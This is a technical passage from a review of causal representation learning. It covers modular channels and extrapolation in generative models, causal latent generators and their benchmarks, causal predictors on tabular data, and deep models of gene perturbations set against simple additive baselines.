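1. Draw two codes, z₁ and z₂, and run the generator on each up to a chosen layer.
2. Take the activations from z₁, but replace one group of channels with the same channels from z₂.
3. Run the remaining layers on the mixture to get a hybrid image.

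Besserve and colleagues call a group of channels modular if each of its possible values can occur with every possible value of the other channels. Every hybrid is then an image the generator could have produced from some code. This makes hybrids plausible, but it also means that hybrids made with a perfect module never fall outside the generator's range. A hybrid outside that range may be a successful extrapolation or just a damaged image.

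To find modules, they swapped one channel at a time between many pairs of images and averaged the absolute change at each pixel, which gave an influence map for each channel. They chose the number of groups by hand, then grouped channels whose maps covered similar regions. For a simple network with one hidden layer, they prove that this recovers the true modules if each module affects some region of the image that no other module affects.

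The method is therefore best at separating things that appear in different places, such as an object and its background. Hair colour and hair texture affect the same pixels, so the method has little basis for separating them. The VAEs that Montero and colleagues tested had a similar limit. They could recombine floor and wall colours but not shape and position.

In a VAE trained on CelebA's celebrity faces, Besserve and colleagues found three groups of channels that corresponded to background, face and hair. Swapping the face group replaced the facial features but kept the hair, and left no visible seams. When they repeated the grouping on overlapping sets of channels, more than 90% of the shared channels got the same label. Agreement dropped considerably with four groups.

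The results for GANs were more mixed. Three groups again worked best in DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, but one of them combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head. In BEGAN, which generates larger faces, swapping channels had a visible effect only when done in two successive layers. One group controlled hair, while the other two split the face less naturally, with the nose and mouth in one and the eyelids and face shape in the other. Image quality suffered only mildly, with the hybrids' FID from real photographs 2% to 16% higher than that of ordinary BEGAN images.

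BigGAN's hybrids combined different kinds of object, such as a teddy bear and a koala. One hybrid of these two was a teddy bear in a tree, and another was an animal with a teddy's texture and a koala's colour. In a later talk, *A causal perspective on reliable and interpretable representation learning*, Besserve (2024) reports that several early layers of BigGAN separate objects from backgrounds, while others separate shape from texture. Besserve describes the modules as an approximate causal abstraction, in which a group of channels represents one high-level property.

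### Why a perfect fit does not reveal the mechanisms

Swapping activations shows what a part of the network does, but not whether it matches a mechanism in the world. Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, study this question by splitting a generator into two functions:

V = f₁(Z) and X = f₂(V)

In their toy example, f₁ marks two points and f₂ draws an eye at each. Stretching the output of f₁ horizontally moves the eyes apart without widening them, which can produce a spacing absent from the training data. The extrapolated class is the set of image distributions we can get by applying a chosen family of transformations, such as stretches, to f₁ while leaving f₂ alone.

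The ambiguity of latent codes returns here, inside the network. If ω is an invertible function that the architecture can absorb into both layers, then

f₂(f₁(z)) = (f₂ ∘ ω)((ω⁻¹ ∘ f₁)(z))

The new pair of functions produces the same images, but stretching its first function can have a different effect. In the toy example, stretching the first function of a wrong pair produces ripples instead of two clean eyes. For a linear version of this example, Besserve and colleagues prove that a pair has the right extrapolated class only if each function is correct up to a scale factor, ignoring the image's constant background level.

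In practice, nobody knows the true pair, so we look for signs that a given pair is wrong. The principle of independent mechanisms implies that f₁ should not be specially adjusted to f₂, so if we transform f₁ at random, a suitable property of the output should stay the same on average. A pair that passes this test is called generic. When the transformations are stretches, the property is the output's power, which measures the strength of its patterns. The spectral ratio is the original power divided by the average power over all the stretches, so it should be close to 1 for a generic pair.

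### An example with four frequencies

We can describe an image as a sum of waves, with finer detail at higher frequencies. A convolution multiplies each wave by a number called a gain, so two convolutions in a row multiply their gains. Suppose there are four frequencies and the true layers have these squared gains:

a² = (1, 1, 4, 4) and b² = (1, 4, 1, 4)

If the input has power 1 at each of the four frequencies, the output has power (1, 4, 4, 16). A second model with squared gains of (1, 2, 2, 4) in both layers gives exactly the same output.

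In the simplified theory, a stretch rearranges the first layer's gains. Stretching by 2 gives frequency k the gain that frequency 2k had, wrapping around after 4, so frequencies 1, 2, 3 and 4 take the gains of 2, 4, 1 and 3. The table shows the power after each stretch:

| Stretch | True layers | Average | Equal layers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 4, 4, 16) | 6.25 | (1, 4, 4, 16) | 6.25 |
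| By 2 | (1, 16, 1, 16) | 8.50 | (2, 8, 2, 8) | 5.00 |
| By 3 | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | (2, 2, 8, 8) | 5.00 |
| By 4 | (4, 16, 1, 4) | 6.25 | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4.00 |
| Average of all four | | 6.25 | | 5.06 |

The two models agree until someone stretches the first layer. The spectral ratio is 6.25/6.25 = 1 for the true layers and 6.25/5.06 ≈ 1.23 for the equal ones. In the second model, both layers are strongest at the same frequency, and every stretch disturbs this match and lowers the power. A shortcut gives the same ratios without trying every stretch:

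ρ = ⟨a²b²⟩ / (⟨a²⟩⟨b²⟩)

Here ⟨ ⟩ means an average over frequencies.

The ratio can be 1 even when the layers are wrong. If we swap the true layers, so that the first has squared gains (1, 4, 1, 4) and the second (1, 1, 4, 4), the output and the ratio stay the same, but stretching by 2 now gives (4, 4, 4, 4) instead of (1, 16, 1, 16).

### How training makes the layers dependent

The equal layers in the example are where stochastic gradient descent tends to end up. This standard training method estimates each step from a small random batch of data, so its steps are noisy. Consider a single frequency, where the gains a and b should multiply to c. With learning rate λ and a noisy observation c′, one step changes the difference between the squared gains to

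(a² − b²)(1 − 4λ²(c′ − ab)²)

Under gradient descent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, the difference never changes. With noisy data, the error c′ − ab keeps fluctuating even after the model fits well, so the difference keeps shrinking. If λ is 0.01 and the squared error averages 1, about 98% of the difference disappears in 10,000 steps. Both gains approach √c. In the example, the true gains multiply to (1, 2, 2, 4), so the squared gains of each layer approach these values.

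This drift is between solutions that fit equally well, so the average training error does not reveal it. The drift also makes separate training runs more alike, which shows that an internal part can be learned consistently across runs without matching the true mechanism.

Later theory supports the existence of such drift. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) proves a related result for any network whose output stays the same when some weights are scaled up and others down. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) covers a broader class of symmetries.

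These results do not show that the drift harms extrapolation in deep networks. With a ReLU between two layers, training can scale up a whole channel and compensate in the next layer, but it generally cannot do this for each frequency separately. Rescaling a whole channel does not change the spectral ratio or the effect of a stretch, so the problem may be smaller in these networks than in the linear example.

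Besserve and colleagues counteract the drift by alternating ordinary training steps with steps that push the spectral ratio towards 1. In 200 simulated runs of a small linear model, the added steps kept the ratio near 1 and brought the layers closer to the true ones. The layers got worse again after very long training, which can happen because wrong layers can also have a ratio of 1.

### Changing hair colour and stretching faces

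Besserve and colleagues then tried these ideas on a VAE trained on CelebA. They used the influence maps to find the channels in the last hidden layer that control hair, and reversed the sign of the weights connecting those channels to the image. The hair turned pink, or green or blue when they also swapped the colour channels, while the haircut stayed the same. Such colours are at least very rare in the training data, and the method needed no labels. But the last layer converts its channels directly into red, green and blue, so this edit is close to recolouring a selected region.

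Stretching all the channels of one hidden layer horizontally by a factor of 1.5 is a harder test, because several layers have to process the change. After 10,000 training iterations, stretching an intermediate layer moved the eyes apart while mostly preserving their size, as in the toy example. Stretching a later layer, which controls finer detail, caused slight vertical artefacts. By 50,000 iterations, these had grown into stronger periodic patterns. The spectral penalty limited this growth and confined the remaining differences to smaller areas.

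The penalty provides better evidence for the theory than the growth of the artefacts does, because longer training changes many other things in a network. Even so, the evidence is weak:

- The VAE was small, with at most 128 channels in a layer, and most of the comparisons were visual.
- The numerical error measured the difference from the same generated image stretched as a whole. It therefore also counted desirable differences, such as eyes that kept their width.
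- The published settings list Adam, a different training method from the one in the theory. Besserve and colleagues show that even a small change to stochastic gradient descent can alter the drift.
- They chose horizontal stretching by hand. The theory does not determine which transformations correspond to changes that could happen in the world.

The spectral ratios measured in the VAE's decoder clustered near 1, while those in the encoder were much more spread out. This fits the idea that the decoder follows the causal direction, from the properties of a face to its pixels. It also suggests that ordinary training had not pushed most of the decoder far from independence.

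### Interventions on larger generators

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed the weights of a single layer in StyleGAN2. They treat the layer as a memory that links a context, such as the top of a tower, to the pattern the generator draws there. A user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another and marks a few similar places. The method then changes the layer's weight matrix W₀ to

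W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The vector k represents the chosen context, C summarises how features occur together, and Λ determines the new pattern. The update is designed to disturb other contexts as little as possible.

The edited models generated horses wearing hats in many poses and church towers with trees growing from them. This is strong evidence that one layer can hold a reusable rule, and that changing the rule can produce images unlike the training data. But the user chooses the new rule, so the results do not test whether the generator can predict the effects of a change in the real world.

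In *Network Bending* (2021), Broad, Leymarie and Grierson scaled, rotated and shifted the channels of StyleGAN2, much as Besserve and colleagues had stretched channels. Broad and colleagues wanted unusual images for art, so they had no correct output to compare the results with. *Explainability-in-Action* (2025) describes similar operations in diffusion models, and *AttentionBender* (2026) extends them to video. In *Real-Time AttentionBender* (2026), adding noise to early layers of a video model affected coarse geometry, while adding it to late layers affected fine detail.

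No published study appears to have tested the spectral ratio in a diffusion model. The theory would need changes to apply there, because a diffusion model runs the same network many times and skip connections can carry information around a layer. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) nevertheless transferred content between images by combining their internal features. *DifFRACT* (2026) intervenes on learned features instead of channels. Its case studies came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features, so they cannot show how often such interventions work.

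In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) ran the closest large-scale counterpart to the original swapping experiment. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate pairs of images from the same starting noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. To find the components responsible for the difference, they trained a language model to answer questions about the generator's activations and ranked 1,375 internal components by their estimated effect on the language model's answers. They then swapped the outputs of the top components between the two generations.

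| Components swapped | Chosen by the method | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 8% |
| 8 | 65% | 9% |
| 16 | 81% | 9% |
| 32 | 86% | 13% |

The percentages show how often an AI judge found that the attribute had changed to its value in the other image. A small share of the network can therefore control a chosen attribute. But this score does not measure whether the rest of the image stayed the same, and the paired prompts already matched in every other respect. Some early components also ranked highly for every attribute, so the parts that matter for different attributes partly overlap.

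## Tests of causal latent models on images and a physical apparatus

Besserve and colleagues looked for causal mechanisms in generators trained in the ordinary way. Causal generators instead build a structural causal model into the network before training. The usual design puts a causal layer between the noise and the decoder. In the linear model z = Az + ν, we can solve for the latent variables:

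z = (I − A)⁻¹ν

The layer computes z from the noise ν, and the decoder draws an image from z. In the earlier weather example, where temperature equals minus altitude plus noise, noise values of 1 for altitude and 0.5 for temperature give an altitude of 1 and a temperature of −0.5. If we lower the altitude to 0 and keep the same noise values, the temperature rises to 0.5. If we instead set the temperature to 2, the altitude stays at 1.

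CausalVAE and DEAR both have a layer of this kind. DEAR trains its causal model with a discriminator, as in a GAN. Causal diffusion autoencoders apply the same idea to the compact semantic code of a diffusion autoencoder.

A causal layer alone doesn't make the latent variables identifiable. A flexible decoder can compute (I − A)⁻¹ν internally, so an ordinary generator can produce exactly the same images from ν. Tying the layer's variables to real factors therefore requires other information. CausalVAE uses labels for the concepts in its training images, DEAR uses labels and some knowledge of the causal structure, and causal diffusion autoencoders use labels and a causal model that the user specifies.

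Counterfactual Generative Networks need no labels for individual factors, because their designers fixed the structure by hand. One network draws the object's shape as a mask m, another draws its texture f, and a third draws the background b. The image is then

x = m·f + (1 − m)·b

at every pixel. A user can ask for the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. This is the kind of known composition rule that Wiedemer and colleagues assume in their theorem, so the ability to recombine comes largely from the rule.

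### Combining two interventions

Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, add a causal layer to an existing model without specifying a causal graph. Their context module sits in front of the decoder and works in three steps:

1. It turns Gaussian noise into a separate noise variable for each concept, such as background colour.
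2. It multiplies these variables by a matrix A₀ to get the concepts. The matrix combines direct and indirect influences, so it does not reveal the causal graph.
3. It maps the concepts linearly to the code that the original decoder expects.

The training data come in groups called contexts. One context contains ordinary images, and each of the others contains images in which someone has intervened on one concept. For each intervention, the module learns a modified matrix, removing the other concepts' influence on the changed concept and learning new values for that concept's noise and effects. A strict intervention would not change the concept's effects, so the module is less constrained than a structural causal model. A user can combine two interventions by making both modifications at once.

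The main test used quad, a set of artificial images with four coloured quadrants and a shape in the middle. In ordinary images, the quadrants' colours and the shape's size and orientation all came from the lower half of their ranges. Each intervention drew one of these six factors from the upper half. The test images had two factors in the upper half, a combination that never occurred in training.

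Markham and colleagues measured the distance between generated and real test images by comparing the two populations along many random directions in pixel space. Lower is better:

| Model | Quad, independent factors | Quad, dependent factors | 3DIdent (rendered objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context module | 0.081 | 0.127 | 0.051 |
| Context module added to a frozen model | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.063 |
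| Context module, contexts merged | 0.306 | 0.203 | 0.068 |
| Original model, contexts merged | 0.248 | 0.212 | 0.056 |
| Ada-GVAE | 0.355 | 0.377 | 0.251 |

The baselines matter here because *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, found that several papers on causal methods did not compare them with non-causal methods for similar problems. The third row is a good control for model size because it has the same extra layers as the first row but can't use the context labels. It does much worse than the first row on quad, so the larger network is not the reason for the improvement.

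The models did not receive equal supervision, though. When the contexts are merged, a model cannot select which pair of interventions to generate, so it produces a mixture of everything in its training data. An ordinary generator that receives the same context labels as inputs would be a fairer comparison, but Markham and colleagues did not test one. The results show that the module uses context labels well, but not that it needs a causal design to do so. Ada-GVAE is also a weak comparison because it reconstructed images much less accurately than the original model, even on familiar data.

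On 3DIdent, the original model with merged contexts almost matched the context module and beat the frozen version. Each 3DIdent result for the context module and the original model comes from a single training run, so a difference of 0.005 means little. The quad results are averages over five runs, and the gaps between them are far larger than the variation between runs.

Most of the test pairs on quad also combine factors that affect largely separate pixels, such as the colours of two quadrants. Montero and colleagues found this kind of recombination easier than combining shape and position. The context module improved generation but not reconstruction. On unseen combinations of independent factors, it needed 0.72 bits per dimension to encode an image, compared with 0.49 for the original model with merged contexts.

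### Do the methods recover the true variables?

To test whether a method has found the true latent variables, researchers need data whose causes they know. Simple images can give encouraging results. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026), for example, recovered the exact causal graph of four on-off variables from 10,000 images of balls and a seesaw, with each image reduced to 256 black or white pixels.

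Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, built a much more realistic test from about 200,000 rendered images and a large collection of videos, with scenes that include falling objects, robots and traffic. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and its R². MCC pairs every true variable with a different learned variable and averages the strength of the correlations. R² measures how well the learned variables together predict the true ones. The table shows scores averaged over three scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refraction.

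| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised network was trained on the true values, and its success shows that the variables are visible in the images. Contrastive Learning captured almost all the information about the true variables but didn't separate them, since its learned variables predict the true ones almost perfectly together but match them poorly individually. Some of the shortfall in MCC may be harmless, because many theorems allow each variable to be transformed separately. For instance, if a method learns z³ instead of a Gaussian variable z, the correlation is only 0.77 even though the variable is correctly identified.

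The data also violated the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change identifies n changing variables only with at least 2n + 1 environments, so three variables would require seven, but the scenes had only four camera views. Mechanism Sparsity assumes a sparse causal graph, which Chen and colleagues did not enforce. Multiview and Contrastive Learning are guaranteed only to recover blocks of variables, so a low MCC does not contradict their theory.

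Chen and colleagues then created a version of the spring scene with enough views for Sufficient Change, and the method's MCC clearly improved. This is good evidence that missing environments caused part of the failure, and it also shows how much a user has to know about the data in advance. In another test, incorrect environment labels reduced Sufficient Change's R² to −6.77.

The problem was no easier with video, where five methods designed for sequences, including a version of iVAE, all had an MCC of about 0.25 or less on the two scenes tested.

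### A light source, two polarizers and a camera

Simulated images lack the noise of real sensors. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a small optical apparatus called a light tunnel, in which a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness shines through two rotating polarizers onto a camera. The researchers control all five hidden causes, which are the three brightness settings and the two polarizer angles.

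The physics is simple. The polarizers let through a share of the light that depends mainly on

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)

Turning both polarizers by the same amount leaves this share unchanged, so the image's brightness can't show the individual angles, but reflections at the edge of the image do. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five causes reliably, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

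Gamella and colleagues tested three methods that rely on different kinds of data. They repeated each test on images from a noise-free simulator to see whether any failure came from the real apparatus.

The researchers gave the method of Buchholz and colleagues 60,000 images from one ordinary environment and five in which an intervention shifted one cause. They chose the causes' values to satisfy the method's assumption of a linear Gaussian causal model. The method's MCC was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. The causal graph it learned averaged 2 errors on simulated images and 7.6 on real ones, and varied greatly between training runs.

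Noise is the most likely reason. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera's sensor, and the polarizer angles affect the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise therefore depends on the latent variables. Even the extended theory of Buchholz and colleagues does not allow this, and their implementation assumes no noise. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes the interventions too hard to detect in latent space.

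A second method compares different views of the same event to recover the causes they share. It consistently recovered the lamp's colours from the camera image and a set of light sensors. It failed to recover the polarizer angles from the image and an angle sensor, although this task looks easier because the sensor's reading is almost the angle itself. The sensor encoder captured the angle, but the image encoder did not. The same image encoder can learn the angles when trained with labels, so the network can represent them, but the multiview training did not produce that representation.

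The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences and receives a record of which cause changed at each step. Each cause should be predictable from its own part of the code but not from the other parts. On real images, the average R² for the correct part was 0.09, while the highest R² for an incorrect part was 0.62. Simulated images gave nearly the same results (0.12 and 0.64), so sensor noise cannot explain the failure.

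Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that the network design or the limited data caused the last two failures, though they searched widely over training settings and consulted the original researchers about two of the methods. They also left out a step that CITRIS's designers had used to choose between trained models, because it requires knowing the true causes. Leaving it out makes the test harder but closer to a real application, where the causes are unknown.

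The apparatus tests only how causes produce observations. The researchers choose the causal relations among the inputs, so the experiment does not show whether linear causal models or single-variable interventions are realistic. A failure here is more informative than a success, because most real systems are much less controlled.

### When the variables already have names

These failures leave open whether causal variables would help with new data if a method did find them. Tables of personal or medical data allow a cleaner test, because their columns already have names and no latent variables have to be recovered. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) examined 16 prediction tasks on such tables. They trained models on some of each dataset's domains, such as groups of people or places, and tested them on another.

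Nastl and Hardt used published research and medical advice to sort the features. When the target is diabetes, education is a causal feature. Obesity is only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning that diabetes can cause it. They then trained models on the causal features alone, on the causal and arguably causal features together, and on all the features.

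Within the margins of error, models that used all features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new domains. On seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less than that of the causal models when the domain changed. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains on all five tasks that had anti-causal features, although these should be the least trustworthy features according to the causal argument.

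The causal models may have done worse because they had too little information, which weakens the comparison. The causal sets were often tiny, with 5 of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital, and on seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. The wider sets reduce this concern because they often contained most of the features, including 39 of 40 for predicting sepsis. Models using the wider sets still did no better than models using every feature.

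Misclassified features are also an unlikely explanation. Nastl and Hardt added and removed individual features, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only notable exception was predicting students' answers, where leaving out the skill being tested helped. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception does not favour causal features either.

On the eight tasks with enough training domains, Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that try to find stable relationships automatically. One of these, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features from which the same classifier is best in every training domain. None of the causal methods beat standard models trained on the wider causal set. They note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a similar conclusion for images in 2020, finding that no method designed for new domains consistently beat ordinary training.

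### Why causal predictors are safest in the worst case

The theory behind causal predictors does not promise the best accuracy in every new domain. It concerns the predictor that solves

min_θ max_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here ℓ is the prediction error and Q ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features X can produce. The causal predictor minimises the largest error if the features include every direct cause of Y and the mechanism that produces Y stays the same. If a predictor relies on a symptom instead, a large enough intervention on that symptom can make the predictor's error as large as we like.

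If the interventions are mild, however, a symptom may still be useful. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new domain, the causes and the first symptom, X₃, all shift by t, while the mechanism for X₄ stays the same. The table shows the average squared error of predictors trained in the old domain:

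| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The error with all features is 1/3 + t²/9. It stays below the error of the purely causal predictor until t is about 2.4, which is a large shift when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. So the results of Nastl and Hardt are compatible with the theory if their domains differ only moderately. They make this point too, and in their simulations causal features also performed better only after a strong shift.

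The second row is usually the most useful option, because it keeps an informative symptom and is still safe. But choosing it requires knowing that X₄'s mechanism does not change. Kostin and colleagues show that a small amount of labelled data from the new domain can replace this knowledge. With enough data from the old domain, the number of labelled examples needed to choose between two predictors is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better, so causal knowledge helps most when a large shift makes the bad options easy to recognise.

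Some evidence from real data fits the worst-case argument. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that a causally motivated method was only competitive with other methods in average accuracy across domains, but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain. Someone who needs a system to work acceptably in every domain could reasonably prefer it.

### Hidden causes that also change

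Mild shifts are one possible explanation for the success of models that use all features. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) give another in *When Shift Happens*, attributing this success to hidden causes that influence both the features and the target, and whose distribution differs between domains.

For example, suppose a hidden variable U is 0 in one training domain and 5 in another, with

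X = U + a little noise

Y = X − 2U

Within each domain, raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, which is the true causal effect. But the two domains are centred on (0, 0) and (5, −5), so a line fitted to all the data has a slope of about −1. In a new domain where U is 10, the data are centred on (10, −10). At X = 10, the fitted line predicts a Y of about −10, while a line with the correct causal slope through the middle of the training data predicts 5. The fitted line is therefore much more accurate on average in the new domain, even though its causal relationship is wrong and it mispredicts what happens when X changes within a domain.

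An extra feature that tracks U would solve both problems, even if it has no effect on Y. Reddy and colleagues argue that many non-causal features are useful for this reason, and that models should learn relationships specific to each domain as well as those that stay the same. In *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 presentation of this work, they report the following accuracy in new domains:

| Model | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
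|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the benefit for the first two models comes from adding the arguably causal features, and the neural network did slightly worse with all the features. These results support using more than the few features that are certainly causal, but they support adding the clearly non-causal ones less strongly than Nastl and Hardt's tests do.

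The two explanations lead to different advice. If the shifts are mild, a causal predictor is still the best protection against severe shifts. If an unobserved cause changes, the relationship between the observed causes and the target can change too, and the worst-case guarantee no longer applies. Food assistance is a likely example, because eligibility rules differ between US states and the same household may qualify in one but not another.

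Better test data could help separate these explanations. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen (2024) argues that a dataset usefully tests causal representations only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. If they persist, a model that relies on them will look as robust as one that has found the causes. Many common benchmarks show a strong positive relationship between accuracy in familiar and new domains, which is a sign that the correlations have not reversed.

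## Tests on gene perturbation data

Cell biology experiments can provide a test with real interventions on variables that nobody has labelled. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers change the activity of chosen genes in living cells, then measure the expression (activity) of thousands of genes in each individual cell. A short guide molecule directs the gene-editing system CRISPR to the chosen gene. One version disables the gene, another (CRISPRi) lowers its activity, and a third (CRISPRa) raises it. A molecular barcode records which guide each cell received.

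The expression levels of genes involved in the same process often rise and fall together. Moran and Aragam suggest treating such a group of genes, called a gene programme, as a single causal variable. The programmes are then the latent variables, and each perturbed gene provides one environment.

A cell can also receive two guides at once, so researchers can train a model on single perturbations, predict the effects of pairs, and compare the predictions with cells that received both guides. Most of the studies below use a 2019 experiment by Norman and colleagues, who activated 105 genes in leukaemia cells, one at a time and in 131 pairs. Since 105 genes form 5,460 pairs, the experiment left 97.6% of them untested, and accurate predictions would save much laboratory work.

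### A causal model of gene programmes

Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, applied their theorem about soft interventions to these data. They built a VAE with 105 latent variables, one for each targeted gene, which predicts the effect of a perturbation in four steps:

1. An encoder turns an unperturbed cell into noise values ν.
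2. A second encoder turns the perturbation's label into a shift a. It learns which latent variable to shift and by how much.
3. A causal layer with a learned graph A computes z = (I − A)⁻¹(ν + a).
4. A decoder turns z into the expression of 5,000 genes.

Measuring a cell destroys it, so the same cell can't be measured before and after a perturbation. The training loss instead penalises differences between the population of simulated cells and the population of real cells that received the same perturbation. It also includes terms that favour accurate reconstruction of unperturbed cells and a graph with few arrows. To predict the effect of a pair of perturbations, the model adds both shifts in step 3.

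Zhang and colleagues trained the model on unperturbed cells and single perturbations, and held out all 112 pairs of perturbations in their version of the data. For these pairs, the R² between predicted and measured average expression was 0.98 across all genes. A model that predicted no change could also score well on this measure, because genes differ widely in their normal activity and most respond little to a perturbation. Across the 20 genes that changed most, the R² was 0.88.

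They did not compare the model with anyone else's, but they did remove parts of their own. The table shows the difference between simulated and real populations, where lower is better:

| Version | Single perturbations | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.324 | 0.432 |
| Without the causal layer | 0.348 | 0.427 |
| Without population matching | 2.97 | 3.36 |

The causal layer helped slightly with single perturbations, which the model had seen in training, but did not help with pairs. Nearly all of the model's success comes from matching populations.

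This result is less surprising once we write out the prediction for two shifts, a and b:

(I − A)⁻¹(ν + a + b) = (I − A)⁻¹ν + (I − A)⁻¹a + (I − A)⁻¹b

The model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to cells uses linear causal relations, so the latent effects of the two perturbations add, whatever the graph. An arrow between two programmes carries an effect from one to the other, but in this model only the decoder can make the combined effect of two perturbations differ from the sum of their separate effects. Their theorem covers nonlinear causal relations, which could produce interactions in the latent space.

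### Additive and sparse models

If adding vectors in the latent space explains most of a model's performance, a model with no causal graph should perform about as well. *Predicting cellular responses to complex perturbations in high‐throughput screens* describes such a model, the compositional perturbation autoencoder (CPA). Its encoder extracts a cell's basal state, meaning its condition apart from the perturbation. CPA then adds a learned vector for each perturbation and decodes the sum. It needs data on each perturbation, and *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* notes that it cannot predict the effect of a new one from its name.

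*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* presents sVAE+, a VAE that relies on sparsity instead of addition. A learned mask limits each perturbation to a few latent variables. The model has no arrows between latent variables, so it is causal only in that it treats perturbations as interventions on them. In simulations with 15 latent variables, its variables had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary VAE.

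The advantage was much smaller on real cells. The researchers held back the 30 perturbations with the strongest effects, then froze the decoder and fitted only the latent shifts for each one. The negative log-likelihood per cell was 775.3 for sVAE+ and 776.3 for the VAE, where lower is better. This gap is consistent across random seeds. However, the test doesn't require a prediction, because the model is fitted to cells with the new perturbation before it is evaluated.

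The sparsity assumption may also fail. A perturbation might directly disturb one process, but researchers usually measure the cells hours or days later, when feedback has had time to spread the effect to other processes.

Bereket and Karaletsos (2023), in *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder*, combined sparsity with addition. In their model, SAMS-VAE, the latent code of a cell is

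z = z_basal + Σₜ eₜ ⊙ mₜ

The sum runs over the perturbations the cell received. Each perturbation has a vector of shifts eₜ and a mask mₜ of zeros and ones, and multiplying them entry by entry removes most of the shifts. Setting every mask entry to 1 gives a model called CPA-VAE, which still adds the shifts across perturbations but no longer makes them sparse.

They first tested new cells with familiar single perturbations, using data from a larger CRISPRi experiment. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and measured average effects:

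| Model | Adds effects | Sparse | Log-likelihood | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE | No | No | −1766.1 | 0.765 |
| sVAE+ | No | Yes | −1761.4 | 0.605 |
| CPA-VAE | Yes | No | −1756.6 | 0.571 |
| SAMS-VAE | Yes | Yes | −1756.3 | 0.765 |

Sparsity raised the correlation considerably among the additive models, but a conditional VAE, which just receives the perturbation labels as an extra input, did equally well. The fitting method mattered even more, since SAMS-VAE's correlation was only 0.302 with a simpler method for estimating the latent variables.

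On unseen pairs of perturbations from Norman and colleagues' data, SAMS-VAE and CPA-VAE often scored within one standard deviation of each other. The conditional VAE predicted average effects about as well as they did. sVAE+ could not predict pairs because it treats each pair as a new perturbation. To predict unseen pairs, a model therefore needs a way to combine perturbations, but sparsity makes little difference.

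### Deep models against simple addition

The additive baseline is the simplest way to predict the combined effect of two perturbations, and it uses no latent variables. It adds the changes measured for each perturbation alone to the unperturbed expression, usually on a logarithmic scale.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep models with deliberately simple methods of this kind. Five of the models were foundation models pretrained on large collections of cells: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The other two were CPA and GEARS, a network that uses prior knowledge about genes. None of the seven beat the baselines at predicting the effects of single or double perturbations.

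Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also reported a simple method that outperformed the leading deep models. *Systema* tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well. One of these baselines predicts the average of all perturbed cells, whichever gene the researchers perturbed. Its success suggests that much of the measured response is common to many perturbations.

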